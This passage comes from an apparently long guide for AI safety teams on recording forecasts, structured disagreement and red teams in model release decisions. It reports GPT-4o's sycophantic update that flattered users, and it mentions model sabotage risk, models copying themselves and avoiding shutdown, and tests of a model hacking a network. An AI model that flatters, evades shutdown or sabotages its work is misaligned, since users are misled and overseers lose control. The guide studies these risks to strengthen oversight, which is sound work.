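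3. **Have each person write a probability alone.** If the team lead says 5% aloud, a colleague who was going to write 40% may write 15%. The group can talk afterwards, and anyone who changes their mind can add a second dated figure.
4. **Record what decision follows from each result**, including an unfinished test. Ideally the decision-maker does this without seeing the forecasts, and the forecasters don't see the decision rule until they have finished.
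5. **Lock the record.** Sending a copy to someone outside the team is enough. People can add to the entry later but can't overwrite it.
6. **Score it** when the result arrives, with the Brier score or a similar rule.

A hypothetical team's entry for a hacking test might look like this once it is complete:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Will the model take control of the main server in the test network, without human help, in at least one of 20 attempts? |
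| Conditions | Up to 48 hours per attempt, safeguards off, March 2 to 13 |
| Doubtful cases | If a tester restarts the network, the attempt still counts. If a tester gives a hint, it doesn't, and the team runs another. |
| Who settles it | A security engineer who made no forecast, by March 16 |
| Forecasts | 5%, 10%, 10%, 20%, 40% (average 17%) |
| If yes | The model stays in testing until outside testers, with the safeguards on, fail to repeat the break-in |
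| If no, after 20 attempts | The model goes to the release review |
| If unfinished, with no success so far | The release review waits |
| Locked | February 27, 6 p.m., copy to the legal department |
| Result | Yes, on attempt 14 |
| Score | Average Brier score 0.70 |

If a tester restarted the network during attempt 14 and the launch is four days away, someone who wants to launch could easily find reasons not to count that attempt. The team decided in February whether such attempts count, when nobody knew which answer would suit them.

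The score of 0.70 is bad, but events with a 17% chance happen about one time in six, so a single entry is weak evidence of how well calibrated the team is.

If the answer had been no, the team would have known only that 20 attempts failed, so it could add a second question, such as whether outside testers given two more weeks will break in. After a few dozen such questions, the team would have some idea of how often its "no" results hold up.

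### What people remember expecting

Once people know how something turned out, they tend to overestimate how likely it seemed beforehand. Psychologists call this **hindsight bias**. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and then judge how likely each of four endings had been. People who didn't know the ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. People who were given a false ending also overestimated how likely that ending had been. In another experiment, people who had been told the ending tried to answer as if they didn't know it, and still rated it too likely.

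People also misremember their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various events were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Later the students tried to recall their answers. For events they believed had happened, most remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had, according to *"I Knew It Would Happen"* (1975).

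If the hacking team remembers its 17% forecast as 40%, it will think it was only mildly surprised and see little reason to change how it forecasts. A dated record prevents that mistake and also helps accident investigators. The June 27 alert before the Hugging Face breach seems obviously important now, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how likely the on-call staff thought a serious problem was. If they had written "3%", an investigator could ask whether the evidence available that day supported it. The investigator would still know about the breach when answering, so a record removes only part of the bias.

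### Better forecasts and better decisions

In *Predict Science to Improve Science* (2019), DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt proposed that researchers routinely collect forecasts of their results before running a study, partly so that readers could see whether a finding that looks obvious was actually expected. In an earlier experiment, *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018), DellaVigna and Pope asked 208 academics to forecast how hard people would work at a dull typing task under 15 incentives. The average forecast was more accurate than 96% of the individual ones. Academics with more citations or higher rank forecast no more accurately than the others, so a safety team should probably record its junior members' forecasts as carefully as its leaders'.

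The best evidence on training comes from a forecasting tournament on world politics. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014), Mellers, Ungar and colleagues randomly assigned some of more than 2,000 volunteers to a short course in probability. It taught them, for example, to start from how often similar events had happened and to average different estimates. The training improved both calibration and resolution. In *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (2016), Chang, Chen and colleagues followed the tournament for four years and found that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6% to 11%. A 10% improvement would lower a team's score from 0.20 to 0.18. The untrained volunteers were scored too, so the comparison doesn't show how much scoring alone helps.

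None of these forecasters had a release to defend. The volunteers could answer when they liked, and the only penalty for a wrong forecast was a worse score. The studies are good evidence that training forecasters and averaging their forecasts improve accuracy, but they don't test whether having a written forecast helps a team make better decisions under pressure.

Clinical trials provide some indirect evidence on the effect of recording forecasts in advance. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) compared large trials of heart treatments funded by a US health institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 reported a benefit on their main outcome, compared with only two of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register that outcome in advance. Before registration was required, researchers may have picked whichever outcome looked best. But existing treatments had also improved by the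 time of the later trials, which made it harder for a new drug to show a benefit, so registration may explain only part of the fall.

Even a registered plan does little good if nobody checks whether researchers followed it. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals and found that 58 departed from the outcomes their researchers had specified. NASA also had a written rule about O-ring damage, but its managers kept waiving it before the Challenger disaster.

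No published experiment appears to have tested whether safety teams follow a locked rule under deadline pressure. A rule can also go out of date, and exhausted people may be slow to notice. Each entry should therefore name someone who can override the rule, and that person should write down why before doing so.

### Sixteen answers about Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026, Anthropic had to judge whether its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. A model that can do this might speed up AI development so much that safety work can't keep pace. Anthropic had set limits for its automated tests in advance, and a model that stayed below them would clearly lack the ability. Opus 4.6 exceeded most of them, so the judgment rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, for which the company had set no limit. It expected only that a model with this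 ability would get "many affirmative responses", according to its *System Card* (2026).

Sixteen survey respondents judged whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and supporting software. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Several of the last five had given other answers that were inconsistent with this view, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that they had either had a different or easier threshold in mind or become more doubtful on reflection. It summarized the result as 0 out of 16.

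METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* says that one of the five never directly answered the question, even after Anthropic got in touch. Fifteen people had therefore put the chance below 50%, and one had given no clear answer. METR originally criticised Anthropic for counting the missing answer as a no, but in the updated review it assumes that Anthropic will correct the mistake.

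A bigger problem was that the lowest answer on offer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Suppose that eleven of the staff privately put the chance at 5% and the other five put it at 30%. The average is

*(11 × 5% + 5 × 30%) / 16 ≈ 13%*

All 16 would tick "under 50%" whether they believed the chance was 1% or 45%. The company was using the answers to argue that the risk was very low, but the same answers were consistent with a nearly even chance.

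Contacting only the people with alarming answers can also bias the result. For example, if three of the eleven doubters and three of the other five had misunderstood the question, all six might switch sides once someone explained it. Asking everybody again would then still give five alarming answers, but asking only the original five would leave two. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic put strong pressure on these people, though it saw only summaries of the conversations, and it rated the issue as minor.

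The survey's wording may also have influenced staff. It opened by telling them that it was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model needed the next level of safeguards, and it put the key question in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR also doubted that staff could judge such things accurately, because developers in its earlier trial had misjudged how AI affected their speed. The staff's estimates of how much Opus 4.6 raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%. Some of that spread may reflect real differences between their jobs, but it gives little reason to treat one person's impression as a measurement.

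METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and months of public use with no credible reports of the model automating research in a dangerous field. With only the evidence in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), METR would probably have disagreed. Some of what convinced METR became available only after the release, so Anthropic couldn't have used it in its decision. Anthropic's judgment seems to have been right, but the survey gave the company little reason to be confident.

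In Anthropic's defence, it published the five awkward answers and called its case "more tenuous than for any previous model". It also prepared an extra report on the risk of the model sabotaging its work, as its policy requires for models that cross the threshold, and it already had the required security in place. If the survey was wrong, the mistake would therefore have mattered less than at a company that took "0 out of 16" as a reason to take no precautions.

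### A better question

METR recommends letting people give any percentage, or at least adding an answer such as "under 1%". It also suggests using neutral wording, surveying more people and recording how long each person had used the model. These changes would fix the scale, but the question would still be hard to score, because the only way to find out whether the model "could" have replaced a researcher is to try it.

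A version that can be settled might read:

*What is the chance that, by May 15, Claude Opus 4.6 will complete at least 16 of 20 week-long research tasks as well as an entry-level researcher would, using any tools we have built by then? Write any number from 0% to 100%.*

Someone outside the survey would pick the 20 tasks from real work that teams hadn't yet started. Two researchers would mark the results without knowing whether a person or the model had produced them. Week-long tasks seem a good choice because managing them was one of the main weaknesses staff reported in the model. Failing the trial would be fairly good evidence that the model couldn't do the whole job, though passing wouldn't prove that it could.

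The trial would be expensive, so the company could decide beforehand when to run it. For example, it could hold the model back until the trial is finished if the average forecast is above 5% or any single forecast is above 20%. The hypothetical staff, whose forecasts averaged 13%, would trigger the trial, even though all of them would have ticked "under 50%" in the original survey. If an answer looks like a misunderstanding, the survey's organizer should send everyone the same clarification and keep the answers from before and after it.

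### What Anthropic did next

Anthropic repeated the survey for its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026. This time one of 18 people thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so within three months. Anthropic suspected that talking to the respondents would lower these numbers, as it had before, but it didn't talk to them. It concluded that the results were consistent with the model falling short.

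The share of alarming first answers was almost the same in both surveys, at 5 of 16 and 5 of 18. Anthropic reached a reassuring conclusion both times, after follow-up conversations in February and without them in April. Since it hadn't published a number that would count as bad news, it's hard to tell what result would have changed its conclusion.

But the survey mattered less by April. Anthropic's formal threshold was now AI that could replace its whole research staff or roughly double the pace of AI progress, both much harder than replacing one junior researcher. The company thought Mythos Preview fell short mainly because of its staff's daily experience with the model, as judged by the executive in charge of its safety policy. Anthropic admitted that the basis for that judgment was hard to explain to outsiders.

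By September, Anthropic no longer listed a staff survey among its tests for automated research. It had a new test called CoBench, in which a model is given the code, logs and messages from a past moment in the company's history and must find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 repeats a figure from the company's August risk report: a model that could replace the research staff should score at least 85%. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives the August scores as 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5 and 62.8% for a stronger internal model.

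This improves on the survey because the problems have known answers and Anthropic published the 85% figure before it reported the score for Mythos 5.1. A low score suggests that a model can't replace the staff, but a score of 90% wouldn't settle whether it can. Staff experience also remained the most important factor in the decision. An evaluator could still forecast the next model's CoBench score and find out clearly within weeks whether the forecast was right, which nobody could do with the question about replacing a researcher.

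### How forecast records fail

**The outcome is vague.** The usual sign is that people argue about what the question meant once the result is known, as with the Anthropic staff who turned out to have had a different threshold in mind. A team can catch this early by inventing ten possible results and asking two outsiders to mark each one yes or no. If the outsiders disagree on any of them, the question needs more work.

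Someone can change a threshold after seeing the result. In one of Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6, biologists used the model to plan how to build a difficult virus. Graders counted the critical failures in each plan, out of a possible 18, so a lower number meant a more dangerous model. In earlier rounds, Anthropic had registered an average below 4.5 as an important warning sign. It later lowered the threshold to 1.8, so a model had to be more capable to trigger the warning. Anthropic says it made the change after more analysis and advice from experts, but doesn't say whether it had already seen the result.

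The result was 6.6, which crossed neither limit, so the change made no difference. A good way to handle such a change is to apply both the old limit and the new one to the first result afterward, and to give the date and reason for the change. The groups in these trials had two, three or four days for testing, depending on the model, which makes models harder to compare even with a fixed limit. The entry should therefore fix the testing time too.

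A company can change a safety limit by rewording it as well as by changing a number. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" an attacker and now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. A company shouldn't have to keep a rule it has learned is wrong. Mowshowitz accepts this, but wants a much higher bar for changing a rule while a decision that depends on it is pending. An easy test is whether the company would have made the same change with no model waiting for release.

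**People adjust their forecasts to please someone.** If the release limit is 2% and most forecasts fall between 1.5% and 1.9%, the forecasters may be working backwards from the limit. Scoring does little to discourage this, because such small differences barely change the Brier score, and forecasters may worry much more about annoying an executive. It would help if somebody outside the reporting line collected the forecasts and passed them on without names. A manager could also compare signed forecasts with anonymous ones on the same questions. If the signed ones are consistently more reassuring, people are probably telling their bosses what they want to hear.

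A team that records forecasts only for its release decisions may have just five after a year, which is too few to score. If it also records four smaller forecasts a week, such as whether a log anomaly will turn out to be a test fault, it will have about 200. People may be tempted to choose easy questions because these raise their score. Whoever keeps the record can prevent this by picking the questions, preferably including a few that the team would rather not answer.

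## Structured disagreement

A team can record five separate forecasts, then meet and settle on a figure that doesn't account for something only the most junior evaluator knew. **Structured disagreement** is a set procedure for collecting separate opinions and arguing over them before a group decides. A team in a release sprint has little time for these procedures, so it helps to know which steps are worth keeping.

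### How a group loses what one person knows

Suppose a team of five is deciding whether to release a model. All five know the same three reassuring facts about it, and each also knows one worrying fact that nobody else does. Each person sees three reasons to release and one to wait. Together they have three reasons to release and five to wait, but they will find this out only if they mention what the others don't know.

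Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, tested whether groups pool information that only some members have. Students met in groups of four to choose among three candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while the other two had four of each. When every member had read all the information, 83% of the 18 groups chose A. In the other groups, each member read all of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, and no two members got the same two. Together, the members of each group still had all the information, and the researchers had warned them that their descriptions might differ. Only seven of these 38 groups (18%) chose A, and all seven had at least two members who favoured A from the start.

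After these discussions, the students remembered more good points about the winner, most of which they had all read beforehand. Many later experiments found the same kind of failure. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports, citing a meta-analysis of 65 of them, that groups are eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the facts are split up in this way.

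Part of the explanation is arithmetic. If each of five people in a meeting has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact they all know will come up 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵), and a fact only one of them knows will come up 30% of the time. If tiredness or hurry cuts each person's chance to 20%, those figures fall to 67% and 20%, a drop of about a fifth for the shared fact and a third for the private one. The percentages are invented, but a rushed meeting could plausibly lose more of what only one person knows.

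The order in which people speak also matters. Anderson and Kilduff (2009) had small groups of students solve maths problems together, and on 94% of the problems the group's final answer was the first one anybody proposed. Groups may often have kept the first answer because it was right. But Lorenz and colleagues (2011) found a similar effect on questions that few people could answer exactly, such as crime statistics. When people could see each other's estimates, the estimates moved closer together without becoming more accurate overall, and people grew more confident. A team could reach 90% confidence this way without gaining any new evidence.

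Tiredness may strengthen the effect. Webster, Richter and Kruglanski (1996) found that mentally tired students gave more weight than others to the first things they learned about a person. The researchers tested individuals, not groups, but a tired team might lean on its first speaker for the same reason.

### Estimating alone, then together

The oldest remedy is to collect people's judgments separately. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the **Delphi method** in the 1950s. Each expert answers alone, then a coordinator sends everyone all the answers without names, usually with reasons, and the experts answer again. After two or more rounds, the coordinator takes the average or median answer.

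In an early trial of Delphi, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs a Soviet planner would need to cut American arms production to a given level. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, and their fifth from 167 to 360. Nobody could check whether the later answers were more accurate, and Lorenz's experiment shows that estimates can converge without improving. A review by Rowe and Wright provides better evidence because it covers studies in which the answer was known or the quality could be judged. Delphi did better than a plain average of people working separately in 12 of 16 comparisons, and better than ordinary meetings in five of eight.

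The **IDEA protocol**, which Australian researchers developed later, lets people talk. The letters stand for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate:

1. Each person looks into the question and writes down a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess and their confidence that the truth lies in that range.
2. A facilitator shows everyone the answers, and the group discusses why they differ. It doesn't have to agree.
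3. Each person answers again, alone.
4. The facilitator averages the second set of answers.

Hemming and colleagues (2018) tested structured disagreement with 76 people in eight groups, who predicted 14 future measurements on the Great Barrier Reef. The group averages were nearly always more accurate than the individual predictions, and people's answers improved after discussion. Discussion helped partly because it revealed that people had interpreted a question differently, as the Anthropic staff surveyed about Opus 4.6 also did. But the reef experts worked remotely, and no product depended on their answers.

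The way a team averages its risk estimates can decide whether a release goes ahead. Suppose five people put the risk at 1%, 1%, 1%, 2% and 10%, and the company's limit is 2%. The company should wait if it uses the mean, which is 3%, but release if it uses the median, which is 1%. The median protects the team from one careless guess, but it also discards the view of the one person who may know something the others don't. A team should choose which average to use before it sees the estimates, and ask the person who said 10% to explain why before anyone estimates again.

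### Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

A company could give more weight to people who judge their own uncertainty well. Roger Cooke, a risk analyst, developed the usual method. Each expert answers about ten questions from their field whose answers the organizer knows or will soon learn. For each question, the expert gives a middle value and a range that they think has a 90% chance of containing the answer. The organizer scores how well the ranges match the answers and how narrow they are, multiplies the two scores, and uses the result to weight that expert's views on the real question.

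For example, an evaluator whose 90% ranges contain nine of ten answers gets substantial weight if the ranges are reasonably narrow. A colleague whose ranges contain only five gets almost none, because someone whose 90% ranges were accurate would miss five or more out of ten about once in 600 attempts. Seniority and a confident manner do not affect the weights.

Colson and Cooke (2017) checked the method on 33 professional studies, using most of the test questions to set the weights and the rest to score the result. The weighted answers did better overall than equally weighted ones in 26 of the 33 studies, mostly because they gave narrower ranges. But they did slightly worse on statistical accuracy, which is a reason for caution if a safety team is mainly worried about overconfidence.

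Evaluators' forecasts from previous months could serve as the test questions for setting weights, but those weights might not reflect their accuracy under pressure. An evaluator who earned a high weight in a quiet March may be less accurate by the tenth short night in June, and would then have more influence than a better-rested colleague. Equal weights seem safer unless the company has a long record for each person.

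### Assigned dissent and real dissent

Averaging estimates helps when people disagree. If all five team members say 1%, perhaps because they all know the same three facts, averaging changes nothing, and the team may need somebody to argue the other side.

In **devil's advocacy**, one person or subgroup attacks the plan. In **dialectical inquiry**, a second subgroup builds a rival plan from opposite assumptions, and the two sides debate. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) compared both methods with consensus-seeking in groups working on a business case. Both methods produced better recommendations than consensus-seeking, and dialectical inquiry brought out better assumptions than devil's advocacy. But members of the consensus groups were happier with their decision and more willing to work together again. Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis supported devil's advocacy over simply taking an expert's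 advice. The results for dialectical inquiry, which also takes longer, were less consistent.

*Uncovering hidden profiles* describes a test on the kind of problem that Stasser and Titus used. Groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that talked freely, but had more personal conflict. The paper recommends the technique only for teams that already criticise each other constructively, and warns that the benefit may shrink when the facts are split more unevenly among members. A short-tempered team three weeks into a sprint would be a poor place to try it for the first time.

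An assigned critic is also less credible than someone who really disagrees. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) compared three versions of the devil's advocate role with a person who really held the minority view. Groups with the real dissenter produced more and better ideas than groups with any of the three. In a related experiment, Nemeth and colleagues found that people who heard a devil's advocate tended to think up more support for what they already believed, perhaps because they felt they had dealt with the objections.

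Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) studied how disagreement affected the information that groups asked for, using 201 employees and managers in groups of three. In some groups, all members preferred the same option at the start, and in others, one member preferred a different option. Some groups of each kind used devil's advocacy. Real disagreement did more than devil's advocacy to keep groups from asking mainly for information that supported their preference.

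It is less certain that disagreement helps when everyone starts out wrong. Stasser and Titus had some groups start out split between the two worse candidates, expecting the argument to bring out candidate A's good points, but only 12% of those 17 groups chose A. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) found otherwise with 135 groups of three. Groups that began in agreement on a wrong option hardly ever found the right one. Groups that began with different wrong options found it more often, and groups with one supporter of the right option did best. The later experiment deserves more weight because it was much larger, but the earlier result is a reason not to rely on argument alone.

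A chair should find out who already disagrees before assigning anyone the role of critic. Asking each person for a private estimate is an easy way to do this. If one person writes 10%, the chair can give them ten minutes to make their case and ask the others to help test it, instead of asking someone who wrote 1% to play the critic. If nobody disagrees, a devil's advocate is better than nothing, and a person from outside the team may be better still.

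### Imagining that the release has failed

The **premortem**, popularised by the psychologist Gary Klein, lets a team collect reasons a plan might fail without asking anyone to object to it. The leader tells the team to imagine that some months have passed and the plan has failed completely. Each person, working alone, writes down every reason they can think of for the failure. Starting with the project manager, team members then take turns giving one reason each until every reason is on a list, which the manager uses to strengthen the plan. The National Weather Service's *The Pre-Mortem*, a worksheet taken from one of Klein's books, allows about an hour for the exercise.

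For a model release, the prompt might be, "It is March. Someone has used our model to break into a hospital network. How did our tests miss it?" Someone who would feel disloyal saying that the tests are weak can answer this question and still be a team player. *The premortem*, a review of the evidence for premortems, describes one of Klein's cases, in which a member of a military software project who had been silent until then pointed out that the algorithms would run too slowly on the laptops used in the field.

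Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989) found that people gave about 30% more reasons for an outcome when they imagined it as certain than when they imagined it merely might happen. The experiment didn't measure whether the reasons were correct. As *The premortem* points out, the researchers never assessed the quality of the reasons either, so the extra ones may not have been useful. Yet Klein's *Performing a Project Premortem* says that imagining an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%", and this is the source of the 30% improvement often cited in articles about the premortem.

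Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) had 178 students assess a university's plan for a flu lockdown in one of five ways, and measured their confidence in the plan. A premortem lowered confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. Confidence rose again after the students proposed fixes, with the largest rise in the premortem group. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found a similar drop in a small experiment on a plan to make students change their passwords.

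Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were overconfident before. Nobody carried out either plan, so these experiments can't show whether the students were overconfident. The later rise in confidence also warrants some care, because a team that has just invented a fix may feel safer before anyone has checked that it works.

The most useful trial for a safety team looked at the risks people found. Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016) gave 101 experienced programme managers and engineers a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. Teams of four to six had 45 minutes to find the risks, using either brainstorming or a premortem. Based on ratings by a panel of senior academics, the premortem teams found more risks that were both original and plausible. They were also better at finding the rare, serious problems that people had missed in the historical case behind the exercise. There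 were only about 20 teams, but the participants were professionals working under a time limit.

Peabody's master's thesis, *Improving Planning* (2017), tested even shorter planning times. Fifty-two army cadets did six field exercises in teams, half of them using a premortem and half the army's standard procedure. The premortem teams committed fewer fouls, were less likely to fixate on one approach, and took no longer. This shows that the method can work when time is short, but the experiment did not test whether it works on exhausted people.

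### When opponents work together

When a disagreement is too deep to resolve in an hour's meeting, the two sides can try an **adversarial collaboration**, in which they agree on what evidence would settle the matter and then look for it together. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this with people who disagreed about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

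In Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues' *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and 11 concerned experts spent eight weeks reading, arguing and forecasting. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics' median estimate of AI risk rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Some of this small change had little to do with the arguments. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

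Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) also found that, in an earlier tournament, four months of discussion and rewards for persuasive arguments barely changed either side's views.

The participants searched for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether an evaluation group such as METR would find, by 2030, that a model could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. Yet learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The two sides also differed on broader matters, such as how fast the world usually changes and how far to trust an argument with many steps. They were much closer on the chance of a wider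 set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, which the sceptics put at 30% and the concerned group at 40%.

Scientists who try this method on their own disputes report more success. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% said that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said no one's had, and 41% said it was complicated. These are the participants' own impressions, and their disputes were ones an experiment could address.

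A safety team is in a better position than the forecasters, because it can often run the test next week, and it only has to agree on what to do. Suppose one evaluator puts a model's risk at 10% and another at 1%, with a limit of 2%. They argue about the answers that get worse on exam-like prompts, and they agree to disguise the exam questions as ordinary requests and run them again:

| | First evaluator | Second evaluator |
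|---|---|---|
| Risk now | 10% | 1% |
| Chance that the disguised test goes badly | 30% | 10% |
| Risk if it goes badly | 30% | 5.5% |
| Risk if it goes well | 1.4% | 0.5% |

After a bad result, both researchers' estimates are above the limit, and after a good one, both are below it. They will still disagree about the probability, perhaps by more than before, but the test will have settled the decision. So it is worth looking for such a test before trying further to persuade each other.

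### Doubts that OpenAI heard and overruled

Good discussion doesn't help if it has no effect on decisions. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's review.

Before the launch, the automated tests of the model's behaviour looked good, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The company had no test for this kind of flattery, known as sycophancy. Some of its expert testers, whose job was to talk to the model, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Managers considered whether to hold back an update with good results because of subjective impressions alone, and decided to launch it. By the Sunday after the rollout they could see that something was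 wrong, and on the Monday they began returning everyone to the earlier version.

OpenAI framed the question in a way that left the testers to prove that the model was bad, as NASA had done with Thiokol's engineers. The evidence in the model's favor was also weaker than it looked. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, and it thinks this may have helped make the model more agreeable. Its trial with users relied partly on the same kind of rating. If people reward flattery, a flattering model will pass that trial, so the good result was weak evidence against the problem the testers had partly noticed.

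OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" after it knew the outcome. The testers hadn't named sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI doesn't say how many of them had doubts, or how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out fine. Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault, and testers feel something is off before launch with 80% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. An update that made them uneasy would then have about a 31% chance of a serious fault, up from 10%. That would easily justify a few more days of testing, though it isn't proof.

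The chair of such a meeting could have asked the uneasy testers how likely they thought they were to be right, and what they would expect to see if they were. Someone could then have tested this in an afternoon by giving the old and new models the same bad business plans and comparing how much each model praised them. OpenAI has since promised to block launches over behaviour problems, even when the only evidence is indirect measures or testers' impressions and the trials with users look good. Someone still has to decide how much doubt is enough to block a launch.

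### AI models as critics

An AI critic might help an exhausted team because it doesn't get tired and has no career to protect. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested an AI system that put counterarguments to 12 groups of four, each with three senior members and one junior. People were more satisfied with both the discussion and the outcome, especially the junior members. The experiment measured how people felt, so it doesn't show that their decisions improved.

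Other systems leave humans out of the argument. *MediHive* (2026) describes a group of AI agents that answer medical questions separately and debate only if agreement falls below a threshold, such as 80%. That saves computing time, but a safety team shouldn't copy the rule. The students in Stasser and Titus's experiment went wrong when having read the same things led them to agree from the start, and AI agents built on the same model may agree for a similar reason. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used AI in a dispute between psychologists, a slower and friendlier setting than a release review.

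A model may also make a poor critic if its training rewarded it for pleasing people, as GPT-4o's did. A company would be unwise to rely on the model being tested, or a closely related one, to find flaws in the evaluation.

A more modest job suits a model. The team could give it everyone's private notes and ask which facts appear in only one person's. A human can check that list in a couple of minutes, and it helps with what groups are worst at, which is bringing up facts that only one member knows.

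### A one-hour version

None of the experiments in this section deprived groups of sleep, and most used students with nothing at stake. The following procedure combines the steps with the best evidence for a team of five, but no study described here tested that combination. Somebody who isn't responsible for the launch date should chair the discussion, and the question and the risk limit should be in writing beforehand.

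| Minutes | Step |
|---|---|
| 0–10 | Everyone writes, alone, a probability, up to three facts that the others may not know, and the finding they trust least. |
| 10–15 | The chair shows all the probabilities without names. |
| 15–30 | Each person reads out their facts, the team lead last. Nobody argues yet. |
| 30–40 | The team holds a short premortem, with five minutes of writing and five of reading out. |
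| 40–50 | The team goes through the best reasons for the highest and lowest figures and looks for a quick test that could change the decision. |
| 50–55 | Everyone writes a second probability, alone. |
| 55–60 | The chair records both sets of figures. The person who will decide writes a reply to each objection that remains. |

The team should estimate the chance of a defined harm rather than say whether it is comfortable with the release. Jarrett (2009), in *How to improve group decision making*, describes a meta-analysis of 72 studies in which groups did better when solving a problem with a correct answer than when seeking a consensus.

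If the team has only 20 minutes, it should keep the private notes, the reading out of facts and the second estimate. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, had groups of three work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The quality of their decisions depended on how much unshared information they discussed, but not on how much they discussed what everybody already knew. Writing the facts down first matters especially for tired people. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (2008), in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, list memory limits among the reasons groups fail to pool what they know, and *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively* reports that people who try to recall the relevant facts before a meeting mention more facts that only they know.

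Each person can spend five minutes on the premortem alone before the meeting and bring the most worrying reason as one of their three facts. Keysor and colleagues found no clear difference in confidence between people who did a premortem alone and people who did one in a group, although with 43 students they could have missed a moderate difference. The team should keep the written reply to objections, even if it has to wait until after the meeting, because without it the decision-maker can listen politely to every doubt and then release the model anyway.

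## Red teams and outside reviewers

A team can reason carefully about a release decision and still be wrong, because its members have all read the same test results and face the same deadline. A **red team** is a group, independent of the people who made a system, plan or argument, whose job is to find what is wrong with it.

At AI companies, red teams usually attack a model, for example by trying to get dangerous instructions out of it. They can also attack the argument that the model is safe. A company might argue that criminals couldn't use its model to rob a bank because the model failed all 20 attempts to take over a test network. A red team could run a 21st attempt, but it might also find a serious flaw in the argument without using the model, by asking why 20 attempts are enough, how closely the test network resembles a bank's, and whether criminals might have better tools than the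 testers.

### How good the evidence is

The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Friendly Fire* (2015) recounts that in the 13th century the Catholic Church appointed a devil's advocate to argue against candidates for sainthood. Armed forces and intelligence agencies now use red teams to look for gaps in their own plans, and the British military's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) recommends the practice to civilian departments too.

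Micah Zenko, who studied red teams in several fields, said in an interview with the Council on Foreign Relations that they are needed because insiders who raise doubts have to challenge people they may sit beside for 16 to 20 hours a day, and can seem to be putting the mission at risk. An evaluator in the rush before a release is in much the same position.

The evidence that red teams improve decisions is thin. Zenko's *Red Team* draws on 17 case studies and more than 200 interviews, but people who work on red teams have reason to think well of them. Longbine's *Red teaming* (2008), a US Army monograph, compares famous commanders' successes with modern military failures in three case studies, but once a plan has failed, it is easy to think of the question a red team should have asked. A review from NDU Press (2017) notes that Zenko's book never settles whether anyone can learn red teaming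 or whether it takes natural talent.

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of similar real decisions made with and without a red team. The closest experiments are on devil's advocates, mostly with students. The case for outside review therefore depends heavily on how likely outsiders are to catch mistakes that insiders miss.

### Why three reviewers may be little better than one

If each of three reviewers misses a flaw 30% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all three miss it is

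*0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7%*

If they share the same deadline, data and assumptions, they may all miss the same flaws, and the chance could be nearly 30%.

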